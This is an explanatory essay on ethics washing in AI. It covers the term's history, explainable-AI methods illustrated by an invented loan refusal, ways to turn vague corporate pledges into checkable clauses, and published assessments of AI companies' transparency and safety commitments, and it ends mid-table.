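# Ethics washing in AI: how to tell real transparency and explanation from lip service, and how to enforce it

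## What ethics washing is, and what it means to explain an AI decision

Ethics washing means publicly signalling a commitment to ethics without adequately acting on it. The term is modelled on "greenwashing", the older name for making a business look better for the environment than it is. Since 2018, critics have applied "ethics washing" mostly to companies and governments that build, deploy or regulate artificial intelligence. An organisation can signal its commitment, for example, by publishing a list of principles, appointing an ethics officer, sponsoring a university institute, or promising an explanation to anyone affected by its software.

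A promise to explain AI decisions is easy to make and hard to check. Software now helps decide who gets a loan, a job interview or a welfare payment. A bank that writes "we explain our decisions" on its website can find out, with some effort, what its software does, but an applicant has only the letter the bank sends her. The methods used to produce such letters come from the field of explainable AI (XAI). Both the people who build these methods and the people who deploy them can promise more than they deliver.

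### From hotel towels to AI principles

The biologist Jay Westerveld coined "greenwashing" in 1986, as Seele and Schultz recount in *From Greenwashing to Machinewashing* (2022). He was describing hotels that asked guests to reuse their towels to save the planet's water, but didn't mention that this also saved the hotels money on laundry.

Wagner (2018), in *Ethics as an escape from regulation*, used the new term "ethics-washing" and credited it to a talk Chris Marsden had given in Cambridge that May. He argued that policy makers who could not agree on rules for technology were turning to ethics as an easier option, so that "'ethics' is the new 'industry self-regulation'". He described a conference panel at which a member of the ethics team at Google DeepMind, an AI company, stressed how ethically the firm behaved and blamed the British government for DeepMind having received the health data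 of 1.6 million people without a legal basis. Wagner set six minimum conditions for taking an ethical commitment seriously: early and regular participation by outsiders, independent oversight, open decision procedures, a stable and justified list of standards, no substitution of ethics for rights, and a clear statement of what happens when the commitment and the law conflict.

In 2019 the philosopher Thomas Metzinger accused the European Union of ethics washing, citing a document he had helped to write. The European Commission had asked 52 experts for ethics guidelines on "trustworthy AI". *No red lines*, by Klöver and Fanta, reports that 26 of them came from industry, counting lobby associations, and only four were specialists in ethics. Metzinger and a colleague were responsible for listing uses of AI that Europe should rule out, including scoring citizens and research on autonomous weapons.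 Industry members pressed for the terms "red lines" and "non-negotiable" to be removed, and the final text contains neither. Metzinger used "ethics washing" to mean this kind of exercise, in which companies keep an ethical debate running to postpone or prevent legislation.

Explanation was one of his examples. The guidelines said that people should be able to demand an explanation when an AI system decisively affects their lives, but did not say how to produce one. In the opinion piece excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, Metzinger complained that the guidelines glossed over "explainability" with rhetoric. He also called them the best document in the world on the subject. Both judgements can be true, because the guidelines may be better than their rivals and still promise explanations that nobody has worked out how to produce.

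Luciano Floridi sat on the same expert group. Floridi (2019), in *Translating Principles into Practices of Digital Ethics*, defined "ethics bluewashing" as making unsubstantiated or misleading claims, or taking superficial measures, to appear more ethical than one is. He distinguished this from "ethics shopping", which is choosing from the many available codes the one that already fits what the company does, and from "ethics lobbying", which is using ethics to delay, weaken or avoid good legislation. What Metzinger calls ethics washing is mostly what Floridi calls ethics lobbying. The two men also disagreed about the guidelines. Floridi thought they would make ethics shopping harder, since a public standard gives companies less excuse for writing their own. His distinctions help in judging a company's promises because the evidence for each practice differs. A company that shops for ethics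 adopts its principles after its practices, one that bluewashes cannot support its claims, and one that lobbies leaves a record of positions on draft laws.

In *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, Bietti (2020) countered that critics of ethics washing had begun to reject moral philosophy itself along with its misuse.

People still accuse AI companies of ethics washing. In 2026 The Week's *Why AI firms are turning to philosophers* reported the suspicion that laboratories hire philosophers to make a public show of commitment to safety. The vocabulary of the companies' promises has changed more than the accusation has. Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026), in *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, searched 424 articles that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, put on its website between December 2015 and July 2025. Only 16, or 3.8 per cent, contained any form of the word "ethics", and 11 of those used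 it once. In 2024 "ethics" and its relatives occurred seven times, "risk" 386 times, and "safe" and its relatives 687 times. These counts measure OpenAI's language, not whether it keeps its promises. But an auditor who searches a company's website only for "ethics" will miss most of what the company has promised, because commitments to be safe, responsible, trustworthy or transparent are also ethics signalling.

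### Signalling, plus something else

The published definitions differ, yet they fit one schema: signalling about ethics, plus X. They part ways over what X is.

Some definitions of ethics washing depend on intention. The Carnegie Council, an American ethics institute, defines it as "feigning ethical consideration" to improve how others see a person or organisation, and feigning is deliberate. Metzinger's definition also involves intention, because it includes the purpose of buying time. Others define ethics washing by behaviour. The journalist Karen Hao, quoted by Seele and Schultz, wrote in 2019 of superficial promises replacing genuine action. Floridi's definition of bluewashing requires both a misleading claim or superficial measure and the aim of looking better than one is.

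The hotel towel example shows how much the versions of the definition can differ. Reusing towels does save water, so if the hotels did what they advertised, their only fault was hiding their motive. Under a definition based on behaviour alone, they might have done nothing wrong.

The behavioural definition is still the one to use when judging a company from outside, because an outsider can compare the company's promises with its conduct. Its motives are much harder to discover, sometimes even for insiders. *When There's no Fun in Funding*, by Herzog, Hoijtink and colleagues, describes the case of a firm that pays for a university chair in anticipation of some future scandal. Applicants for the post cannot know what the money is for. If the person whose reputation the firm is borrowing cannot see its intention, a regulator reading its annual report is unlikely to see it either.

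One drawback of this definition is that it counts a sincere company that breaks its promises as ethics washing and excludes a cynical one that keeps them, though the cynical company's customers have little to complain about. Another is that it relies on the phrase "well enough", which no formula can replace. The definition is easier to apply to a specific promise, such as sending written reasons within 30 days, than to a promise to "value transparency", which almost any conduct fits. Its advantage is that the judge needs no theory of ethics, because she compares the company's conduct with its own promises.

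A company can therefore behave badly without ethics washing. A lender that refuses everyone from a poor district is discriminating and may be breaking the law, but it isn't ethics washing if it has never advertised its fairness. If it does the same while advertising "fair and explainable AI", it also creates a false impression that keeps people from examining its decisions.

Readers often confuse ethics washing with AI washing. *AI Washing and the Erosion of Digital Legitimacy* (2026) defines AI washing as exaggerated or false claims about using AI, as when a firm sells an ordinary product as "AI-powered". The paper counts ethics washing as one type of AI washing, and gives the example of a company that publishes an AI ethics pledge but has no policy, board or audits to support it. It is clearer to separate the two, because AI washing misstates what the technology is, while ethics washing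 misstates how responsibly someone uses it. *AI-washing* (2025) also applies the term to companies that deny using AI. It gives the example of health insurers such as UnitedHealth, which denied using algorithms in coverage decisions while acquiring a firm known for its predictive software. Such denials can prevent explanation, since patients will not ask how an algorithm reached its result if they do not know that one was involved.

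### One refused loan

Suppose a bank scores loan applications with a model made of several hundred decision trees, which it has fitted to the records of past borrowers. An applicant earns 28,000 euros a year, owes 12,000, has missed one payment and has held her job for nine years. The model puts her chance of repaying at 0.58. The bank lends at 0.65 and above, so it turns her down. (The figures are invented.)

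Transparency here means disclosing information about the system or its maker. The bank might publish that it uses a model, what data it trained the model on, how often the model errs and where it is known to work badly. This information is the same for everyone. An explanation is an account, addressed to someone, of why the system gave a particular output or how it behaves in general. The bank could supply either without the other. The applicant would learn almost nothing about her refusal from the published code for every tree, and a regulator could not learn how often the model is wrong from a clear letter to her.

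Some models need no separate explanation. If the bank uses a points table that adds points for income and subtracts them for each missed payment, the applicant can work out her own score. Nobody can do that with several hundred decision trees, so the bank has to produce one of several kinds of post-hoc explanation, an account constructed after the fact.

A feature attribution gives each input a share of the credit or blame for the output. One common method borrows the Shapley value from game theory, where it is a rule for dividing a joint payoff among players. The method brings in the inputs one at a time, records how far each one moves the score, and averages the result over every possible order. The shares then add up to the distance between a starting point and the applicant's own score. If the average applicant scores 0.70, hers might break down like this:

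0.70 − 0.11 (debt) − 0.04 (missed payment) − 0.03 (income) + 0.06 (years in job) = 0.58

The bank chooses the starting point. If it compares her only with approved applicants, whose average might be 0.80, the same four inputs have to account for a drop of 0.22 instead of 0.12, and their order of importance may change.

A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to differ for the decision to change. For example, the bank would have lent to her if she had owed 9,000 euros instead of 12,000. This is easier to act on than a list of decimals, but several counterfactuals are usually true at once. The bank might also have approved the loan if her income had been 35,000 euros, or if she had had a clean payment record and a slightly smaller debt. The bank chooses which counterfactuals to tell her, and a true one can leave out the factor she would most have wanted to dispute.

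The bank could also fit a surrogate model, a simple model that imitates the complex one, and show her that. The surrogate might be a single rule that refuses anyone whose debt exceeds 40 per cent of income. Hers is at 43 per cent. The bank can test the surrogate's fidelity, meaning how often its outputs match the complex model's, by running both on old applications. If they give the same answer on 920 out of 1,000, fidelity is 92 per cent. An explanation also needs faithfulness, which means that it names the factors that produced the output. If the complex model refused her because of her postcode, the debt rule would match its output but would not be a faithful explanation. A bank could therefore use such a rule for fairwashing, the use of an explanation to make an unfair model look fair.

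The bank chooses a method, a comparison group and a rule for which reasons to mention first before the applicant sees the explanation. An explanation specification fixes those choices in advance for all applicants. Without one, the bank can choose case by case, and its interests differ from the applicant's. She wants the loan or grounds to contest the refusal, while the bank probably wants to close the file.

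### Two ways for a promise to come apart

Suppose the same bank announces that it will give every refused applicant the reasons for its decision, so that she can understand and challenge it. Organisation theorists have named two ways this can go wrong.

The older idea comes from *Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977), which separates an organisation's formal structure (its chart of offices, policies and stated goals) from its daily work. Organisations often adopt a structure because society expects it, and doing so gives them legitimacy whether or not the structure works. Following it in daily work can be costly or awkward, so they let the work depart from the structure and rely on confidence and good faith instead of inspection. Later writers call this gap between what an organisation says and what it does policy–practice decoupling. Our bank would be an example if it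 bought an explanation tool, announced the purchase, and went on sending every applicant the sentence "you did not meet our lending criteria". This would also be symbolic compliance, because the bank would appear to keep its promise without changing any decision or letter.

Bromley and Powell (2012) argued in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* that attention to this gap had hidden a second, more common and more consequential one. In means–ends decoupling, the organisation carries out its policy, but the policy does not achieve its purpose. Suppose the bank runs the tool on every refusal and sends each applicant an accurate table of attributions, as it promised. An applicant reads "debt: −0.11" and cannot tell whether the bank has the wrong figure for her debt or what she might do about the refusal. The officer who hears her appeal never looks at the table.

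An inspector who counts letters will catch the first failure but miss the second. Bromley and Powell expected means–ends gaps where it is hard to see how an activity relates to its goal. They said such gaps make internal structures more complex, lead to endless reform, and divert resources from the core purpose. Explanation is an activity of this kind, because a bank can count explanations far more easily than it can find out whether anyone understood them. In management research on corporate responsibility, *How Companies Restrain Means–Ends Decoupling* (2024) calls for a shift from asking whether companies carry out their programmes to asking how those programmes affect society and the environment.

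Whether the second gap amounts to ethics washing depends on the wording of the promise. Our bank said "so that she can understand and challenge it", so its promise included that purpose. If the bank had promised only a list of factors, it would have kept its promise by providing the accurate table, even though the table was useless.

Neither gap proves bad faith. Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012), in *Faking It or Muddling Through?*, studied 17 multinational companies in seven sectors. In groups of two or three, they compared firms of similar size in the same industry, some of which carried out their social responsibility policies and some of which largely did not. They interviewed 169 executives and 190 outsiders such as campaigners, regulators and unions. Where outsiders could see little of what went on inside a company, managers who left policies unimplemented did so on purpose, according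 to how they saw their interests. Where outsiders wanted incompatible things, gaps opened without anyone planning them, as units improvised and managers read the situation differently. The interviews date from 2005 to 2007 and have nothing to do with AI, but it is easy to imagine the second pattern in a bank whose customers want one plain sentence, whose regulator wants completeness and whose fraud team wants nothing disclosed.

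An outsider may not be able to tell at first whether an organisation is faking or muddling, but what it does later helps to show which. A bank that discovers its letters explain nothing, says so, and changes either the letters or the promise has failed honestly. If it knows but leaves the letters as they are and the promise on its website, it is signalling without matching conduct, whatever anyone intended at the start.

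### Who has to answer to whom

Even a good explanation does not make the bank accountable. Accountability is a relation between an actor, here the bank, and a forum to which it must account for what it did, such as an ombudsman, a court or a supervisory agency. The forum can question the actor, judge its answers, and impose a consequence such as a fine or an order to decide the case again.

If any part is missing, the relation fails. The applicant with her letter can ask questions and may well form a judgement, but she cannot make the bank do anything. Wagner saw the same gap in the Internet Governance Forum, an international space for discussing how to govern the internet that has no mechanism for carrying anything out. He objected to the Commission's plan for ethics guidelines on similar grounds, because it restated existing fundamental rights as voluntary commitments that nobody could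 claim, with no legal recourse if they were violated. (The EU has since passed a binding AI Act.) An explanation is best understood as an input to accountability. It gives a forum something to question, provided that a forum exists and the explanation is true.

### The case against the accusation

Using the term "ethics washing" can itself do damage. Bietti accepts that companies use the language of ethics to defend light regulation, but she worries about a reaction she calls ethics bashing, which treats ethics as nothing more than the boards, codes and stakeholder groups that companies set up in its name. She finds at least three misunderstandings behind this reaction. Critics mistake philosophy for a communications strategy, see it as a rival to political organising, and dismiss it as ivory-tower talk. Bietti sees moral philosophy as a way to examine which practices and policies are justified,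 and it can be used to question self-regulation too.

She has a point, as the loan example shows. It takes moral judgment to decide whether a bank owes a refused applicant reasons, how much its trade secrets should weigh against the applicant's claim, and how closely conduct must match a promise. Accusing a company of ethics washing therefore already involves some moral reasoning.

Some critics remain unconvinced. Tafani, in *What's wrong with AI ethics narratives*, argues that such narratives turn political issues into technical ones and collective issues into individual duties, and so help technology giants evade democratic control. She sees the problem as monopoly power, to be addressed with legal tools. Green (2021) is closer to Bietti. He too finds that business and science have taken up ethics in superficial ways that remove its politics, but he says that hardly anyone disputes whether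 to be ethical; people disagree about what "ethics" entails and who gets to define it. Even if one accepts Bietti's distinction, ethics proved easy to misuse, perhaps partly because so much of it came as lists of general principles, which don't commit anyone to a particular act.

Ethicists inside companies and funded projects often give a more personal defence, that if they leave, someone worse will take their place. Herzog and colleagues answer that this reasoning could pressure a person into almost anything. They want academics to set limits together, so that anyone who refuses knows others will too.

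The Oxford philosopher Edward Harcourt raises a newer objection in *Expert Comment* (2026). He condemns ethics washing, which he compares to getting a clean bill of health from a dishonest doctor. But he thinks that blaming AI can turn into "us-washing", in which we whitewash ourselves. As an example, he describes a notice he once saw taped to the back of a railway station till that read "smile when you give change". He argues that a society that orders its cashiers to smile should not be surprised when it builds machines that offer sympathy on cue. He also holds consumers responsible, because blaming only greedy producers would be us-washing too.

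Tafani's argument suggests a reply: blaming everybody is convenient for the few who made the decisions. Harcourt is surely right that a lending model fitted to past loans will repeat the lenders' habits, and that blaming the model hides this. But where values come from doesn't determine who must answer for a promise. The public's taste for friendly machines may help explain why a bank delivers its refusals through a chatbot. The bank still chose the model and published the promise, and an ombudsman can summon the bank.

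## Reading a promise and checking it against what was published

An ombudsman who summons the bank needs a specific promise to hold it to. Few published promises are specific enough, so anyone who wants to check one usually has to rewrite it in more specific terms first.

### From a pledge to clauses

A promise is checkable if an outsider with access to the records could tell whether the company kept it. A reader can test each sentence by asking who owes what to whom, by when, how anyone will measure it, what happens if the company fails, and who may change the terms. If the company leaves any of these questions open, it can answer them later to suit itself.

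Suppose the bank pledges "clear and accurate explanations for every refused applicant". This names a duty and the people who benefit from it. But it sets no deadline, and it leaves unclear whether "refused" covers someone who asked for 20,000 euros and got an offer of 5,000. "Accurate" could mean that the bank copied her debt correctly from her file, or that the debt really was why the model turned her down. An auditor could rewrite the pledge as five clauses. (These numbers are invented too.)

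1. **Coverage.** The bank sends a written explanation to everyone it refuses, or offers less than they asked for, within 10 working days. Each quarter it matches its list of refusals against its list of letters. At least 99 per cent of the letters must have gone out on time, and all of them within 20 working days.
2. **Accuracy.** Each letter gives the main reason for the refusal and a change that would have led to approval. Each quarter an outside auditor draws 400 letters at random, makes the stated change in each applicant's file and reruns the model. The refusal must turn into an approval in at least 380 cases.
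3. **Clarity.** Each quarter the auditor asks 200 refused applicants, also drawn at random, what counted most against them and how they would correct a mistake in their file. At least 160 must get both answers right.
4. **Consequence.** An applicant whose letter is late or wrong receives 50 euros and a fresh decision from a loan officer within 15 working days. If the bank misses any threshold two quarters running, it stops refusing people by model alone until the auditor confirms that it has fixed the fault.
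5. **Change.** The bank publishes any amendment 90 days ahead, with its reasons and the old wording beside the new. No amendment affects applications already made, and the bank may lower a threshold only if the ombudsman agrees.

The clause should state the sample size. A bank whose letters are right only 85 per cent of the time would still get 38 or more out of 40 right by luck about once every twenty quarters, but it would almost never get 380 or more out of 400.

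The accuracy test catches false statements but not selective ones, so the bank could still mention the debt and omit the postcode. The thresholds are also debatable, since 160 out of 200 leaves one applicant in five confused, but stating them as numbers at least makes that debate possible.

An auditor who rewrites a vague pledge in this way makes choices the bank never agreed to, so it is fairer to send the bank the clauses and ask which ones it accepts. If the bank rejects 95 per cent accuracy and offers 80, the auditor has a sign, before reading any letters, that they may fall short of 95.

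If a promise is precise, even hostile critics can agree on whether a company kept it, though they may still think it promised too little. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it signed a memorandum with California's attorney general. One term required the nonprofit foundation that controls the company to add, within a year, a director who does not also sit on the board of the business. In a scorecard called the *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), critics of the company concede that the appointment of the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano in September 2026 met this term about six weeks before the deadline. They are still unhappy because they wanted an independent board, whereas the memorandum required one more director, and only two of the foundation's 11 directors now sit on its board alone.

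### Words that empty a promise

On 9 November 2026, a group of governments and AI companies signed the Paris Call, a declaration on AI safety, at a meeting hosted by President Emmanuel Macron of France. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) commits developers of the most capable models to support testing by independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The same sentence qualifies this further with "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A developer that lets no outsider test its models today could argue that it keeps this promise by changing nothing.

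The declaration's signatories also agree to publish the "non-sensitive findings" of their evaluations, but do not say who decides what is sensitive. They recognise the value of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help" with sharing news of serious incidents, which a single meeting could satisfy. None of the commitments has a deadline. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, notes that the signatories set no shared limits on risk, and reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the declaration lacks teeth.

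Sources disagree about who made the promise. Government.nl lists nine governments and nine companies, while Stanciuc lists six governments and ten companies. Her list adds Sakana AI and leaves out Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Anyone who wants to hold Sakana AI to the declaration would first need to find out whether it signed.

In firmer parts of the text, developers commit without qualification to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to put in place ways of shutting down models under their control, including during training. These commitments have no deadline or measurable standard, but an auditor could already ask each signatory for the relevant documents.

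A company can also make a promise meaningless by using a vague verb or a narrow scope. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines line by line the commitments that the White House obtained from AI companies in 2023. In one, the companies "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams", and it is hard to say what would break that commitment. The first version applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market. Read literally, this meant that a company could sign and have no obligations if it never overtook its rivals. Two months later, the White House changed the point of comparison to each company's own most advanced model.

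"As far as feasible" is a particularly convenient phrase for anyone who promises explanations. If our bank promises to explain its refusals "as far as feasible", it can plead that several hundred decision trees are too complicated to explain. But the bank chose to buy that system when a points table would have been easy to explain, so it largely created the limit itself.

Some of this vagueness comes from public policy. Nannini, Balayn and Smith (2023), in *Explainability in AI Policies*, compared what official EU, US and UK documents since 2018 call for in explanations. They found that the policies often relied on coarse notions of what an explanation is and left a lot to the discretion of whoever provides it, which creates opportunities for ethics washing. For example, the EU's data protection law requires "meaningful" information about the logic of an automated decision but sets no baseline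 for what kind of explanation is enough. Nannini and colleagues also give an innocent reason for the vagueness, which is that experts disagree about what makes an explanation valid. An applicant may want grounds for an appeal, while a developer wants to find a bug and an auditor wants to know whether the system is fit for use. A bank that borrows the word "meaningful" from the law should therefore say for whom and for what purpose.

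A company that keeps the right to revise a promise can undo even a well-drafted one. In 2023 Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, promised to pause the training of more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. The policy let Anthropic's own board approve changes. In February 2026 the company dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. It argued that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the less careful ones would set the pace and the world might end up less safe.

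According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), a review panel for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or eliminated commitments to pause at specified danger thresholds. The panel called this "moving the goalposts" and said it had undermined safety frameworks across the industry. It still ranked Anthropic first among the companies it reviewed, with a C+. The Midas Project, a watchdog that tracks changes to these policies, reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that companies seem to set commitments aside when they conflict with releasing a model. It adds that the companies write the standards they use to grade themselves.

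Outsiders valued Anthropic's pledge because it was supposed to hold even when pausing would hurt the company. Anthropic may well be right that a lone pause would achieve little, but it had rivals in 2023 too. A company that means "we will pause if the others do" can write that from the start. Anthropic did change its promise openly, which is better than keeping the words and ignoring them. But people who had relied on the old version, such as employees who joined because of it, got less than they had expected. This is why the bank's change clause requires notice and someone else's consent. Some laws make published promises binding, but they help less if the company can rewrite the promise at will.

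### What a company's vocabulary can show

An auditor with a whole website to check may want to count words. Wilfley and colleagues, who found that OpenAI's web articles rarely mention ethics, show both the use and the limits of this method. They combined those articles with 30 research publications, sorted the vocabulary into 75 concepts and counted how often each one appeared per year. They then read the passages about ethics.

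Reading the articles revealed things that the word counts could not. OpenAI had tagged 52 research articles "Ethics & Safety", but only seven used any form of the word "ethics" in the text. The article that used it most announced the appointment of a compliance officer whose previous job title at Uber included the word. Reading also showed that a surge in the word "policy" in 2017 and 2018 came mostly from reinforcement learning, a way of training software by reward, in which a "policy" is the rule a program follows to choose its next action. The counts alone might have suggested a new interest in government.

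Wilfley and colleagues conclude that they found significant ethics washing. Word counts cannot establish that, but the study does support a narrower worry that OpenAI's vocabulary of risk and compliance may leave out questions of justice. OpenAI also changed the label on a 2023 article from "Safety & Alignment" to "Safety", and the researchers could see this only because the Internet Archive had kept an old copy. Anyone who plans to check a promise should therefore save a dated copy on the day they read it.

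### What companies delivered

The White House commitments are a good test of whether companies keep their promises, because 16 companies signed the same text, 15 in 2023 and Apple in July 2024. Nobody set up a way to monitor what they did next, so Wang and colleagues built one. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text, and searched what the companies had published up to the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363, roughly three-quarters, and the whole group settled the rest by discussion. Vague wording in the commitments caused much of the disagreement.

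The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI did best with 83 per cent, and Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, did worst with 13. Companies scored lowest on securing model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and let anyone who steals them run it. The average there was 17 per cent, and 11 companies scored zero. Companies averaged 34 per cent on rewarding outsiders who report flaws. Only Google and Inflection could show that they had empowered their trust and safety teams.

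All 16 companies described what their models could do, which also helps advertise them. Of the 30 indicators, the closest to a promise of explanation is the one on supporting initiatives that help citizens understand the technology's nature, capabilities, limitations and impact, and no company met it.

The scores depend on public evidence, so 53 per cent is not the share of promises that the companies kept. A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, and a company may have done the work without publishing anything. Only one of the eight commitments required public reporting. Some of the scoring was generous. Companies that generate no images or sound received the full score for marking such content as AI-made, which helped to lift that area to 92 per cent. Meta earned a point for protecting children through its work with child-safety organisations, even though encryption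 on its platforms prevents the detection of child exploitation.

The study does establish that outsiders could not confirm nearly half of what the companies had promised the public through the White House. Wang and colleagues recommend that each commitment specify a goal and what evidence would show that the company met it. They also recommend that commitments fit the signing company's business and that the public be able to verify them, for instance through a report six months later.

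The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much companies disclose, regardless of what they have promised. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that other products rely on. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, December 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Of these, 34 concern what goes into a model, such as data and computing power; 30 concern the model itself; and 36 concern its use and effects. Seven companies submitted their own reports, and the researchers compiled reports for the other six. Each company could then respond to its draft score and clarify or add disclosures, which raised scores by almost ten points on average.

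The 13 companies averaged 40.69 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest mark in the three editions so far, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Companies were most secretive about the properties of their training data, where they met 15 per cent of the indicators. They met 25 per cent of those on how people use their models and 26 per cent of those on computing power.

The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, but both the indicators and the group of companies had changed. The 2025 edition was the first to change the indicators, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline*. The researchers wrote 55 new ones, altered 36 and kept only nine, and they deliberately made several harder to meet. Four of the 13 companies were new, and they scored 32, 26, 14 and 14, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Without them the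 average is about 49. The change in companies therefore explains a large part of the drop, and the harder indicators explain an unknown share of the rest.

Some of the decline is real. In 2024 the Israeli company AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training, but in 2025 it did not. Companies also cooperated less with Stanford CRFM, which reports that 74 per cent of those it contacted agreed to submit a report in 2024 and 30 per cent in 2025. Anthropic and Mistral were among those that stopped. This also affects the scores, because the 2024 reports included information that companies had never published before. Several companies disclosed less than they used to, but nobody can tell from the two averages how much less.

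### When there is plenty to read and little to learn

In *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026) want companies to ask who a disclosure is for and what decision it might inform. (Wallace works for the Partnership on AI, which publishes recommendations on disclosure, and Allison-Hope advises it.) These questions are also useful to an auditor, because a company may publish a great deal that has no bearing on any decision its readers face.

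Information can arrive too late to be useful. If the bank's explanation reaches the applicant after the deadline for appeals, she can't use it to appeal, however accurate it is. Only four of the 13 companies in the Index evaluated the risks of their flagship model before release and published the results when they released it. Customers of the other nine had no such results when deciding whether to use the model.

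Readers may also have no way to verify what companies tell them. Twelve of the 13 companies published test results showing what their models could do, but only two released the code and prompts that would let an outsider repeat the tests. The gap is wider for AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* reports that 25 of the 30 agents examined came with no internal safety results and 23 with no data from third-party testing.

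The worst case is a document that covers everything except the decisive point. None of the 13 companies adequately disclosed how much its test questions overlapped with its training data. A model trained on the test questions may be recalling answers instead of working them out, so a high score means little unless readers know the extent of the overlap. Many of the companies publish a "model card" or technical report to describe their models. Wan and colleagues still found that six companies, including Google and OpenAI, met none of the four indicators on information about the model itself, such as its size and architecture.

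The social network X has had all of these problems with its recommendation code. In March 2023 its owner, Elon Musk, promised that Twitter, as X was then called, would publish all the code it used to recommend tweets. At the end of that month the company released a large part of it, including the formula that combined predicted likes, replies and other reactions into a single score. It held back the trained models that made those predictions, the data behind them and the code for advertisements. Outsiders could see how much a reply counted compared with a like, but not work out why a particular post had reached a particular person. Twitter then kept changing the live system and rarely updated the public copy.

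In January 2026 Musk made a promise that was much easier to check. He said X would publish its new recommendation code, including the code for advertisements, within seven days, and would repeat this every four weeks with notes on what had changed. The first release came after ten days, three days late. On that schedule X was due to publish another eleven releases by the start of December 2026, and anyone can count them in the dated history of the public repository. But the new system leaves most of the ranking to one large trained model, so the code without that model's weights reveals less than the 2023 code did. An auditor would therefore want a clause that specifies the contents of each release as well as its date.

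### "We can't publish that"

Companies often reply that disclosure would help thieves and competitors, and sometimes they are right. Wang and colleagues accept that publishing every detail of how a company guards its model weights could weaken the protection. Similarly, a bank that listed its fraud checks in every refusal letter would help fraudsters evade them.

Security is a weaker reason for withholding information when a company's rivals already disclose the same thing. In the 2025 Index, eight of the 13 companies described their measures against the theft of model weights, including Anthropic and Google, which both cite security as a reason for withholding other information. Wan and colleagues think disclosure at that level does little or no harm to security. They also suggest that companies may have legal motives for withholding information. Listing training data may give evidence to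 authors who are suing over copyright, and reporting risks may increase a company's liability.

Trade secrets are a harder reason for withholding information to dismiss. IBM and Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses, both disclosed what their flagship models cost to build, which IBM put at $10 million. This shows that a company can publish such information and survive, but not that OpenAI or Google could do so with as little harm to their business. IBM sells mainly to businesses, which have reason to ask about training data and risks before they buy, so it gains from openness in a way that a company selling to the public may not.

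A company that has good reason to keep something secret can still say what it is withholding, why, and who has seen it instead. In the Index, a company can similarly earn the point by explaining that it lacks the information and naming the business partner that holds it or, in most cases, by making clear that a contract forbids disclosure. Our bank could add a sixth clause to its pledge, under which it would keep its fraud checks out of the letters, say so in each affected letter, and show the checks to its supervisor once a year. It could not use that clause to withhold the debt figure it holds for the applicant, because she needs it to find out whether the bank has made a mistake.

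## Checking whether the people in charge of ethics have power

A company that keeps its fraud checks or test results private asks outsiders to trust the insiders who see them. It will often point to an ethics office, a responsible AI team or an advisory board to justify that trust. Such a body is easy to set up, and announcing it signals a commitment, so an auditor has to find out whether the body can change what the company does.

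### What would stop if the office closed

In *How Can We Know if You are Serious?*, Biddle, Nelson and Olugbade (2025) propose a test for whether an ethics office is symbolic, meaning that it advertises itself as promoting ethical values but doesn't promote them. The members of a symbolic office may be serious people who write careful recommendations, but the office lacks power, the ability to make others do something they would not otherwise have done.

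The test draws on a 1971 theory of why some departments have more influence than others. According to this theory, a department has power if it copes with uncertainty that affects the rest of the organisation, is hard to replace, and does work that is central to the organisation.

Suppose our bank has a responsible AI office. The bank can't know whether a new lending model will treat some district unfairly, or how customers and regulators will react if it does. The office copes with that uncertainty if its judgement affects how the bank builds the model or whether the bank uses it. The office is hard to replace if its members know enough about both ethics and machine learning to spot a technical choice that could hurt people, and can also get engineers to listen. It is central if its work connects with everyone else's and the main business would quickly slow down without it. Closing the office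 would disrupt the business within days if the bank needed its approval to launch a model, but might not if the office mostly wrote an annual report.

Biddle and colleagues say that an office has power if it meets each condition to any degree above zero. They also say that closing a powerful office would cause significant disruption, which is a much stricter test. An auditor should use the stricter test, because almost any office with a few competent staff would meet each condition to some degree.

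An ethics office that must sign off every project at the bank may never refuse one. Closing it would cause chaos, but its reviews may have no effect on the projects. Its record of refusals is therefore better evidence of power than its place in the approval process. An office that rarely refuses could still have power, since engineers who expect a refusal may fix the problem first. In that case, the office should be able to produce plans that changed after it commented on them.

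Companies seldom grant this kind of power without pressure. Biddle and colleagues think the pressure could come from customers and the public, from governments, or from people the company needs to keep, such as major investors and engineers with scarce skills.

They also consider the objection that their test demands too much, since an office that only puts up posters might still lead a researcher to think of a harm she would have missed. They accept this and don't claim that every company with a weak office is ethics washing. But a company that advertises the office as its safeguard has promised that the office does more than raise awareness.

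### Putting the questions to a company

Biddle and colleagues sort an investigator's questions into three groups: whether the body is a genuine ethics office, whether it has power, and what capacity it has to monitor others and they have to monitor it. An auditor could put some of them to our bank as follows. (The answers are invented.)

| Group | Question | An answer that counts in the bank's favour | An answer that counts against it |
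|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine office | What has it required of the teams that build models? | A dated rule against using postcodes, with reasons | A list of values |
| Power | Has it ever refused a project or forced a change? | Two refusals last year, with the files | "We work closely with product teams" |
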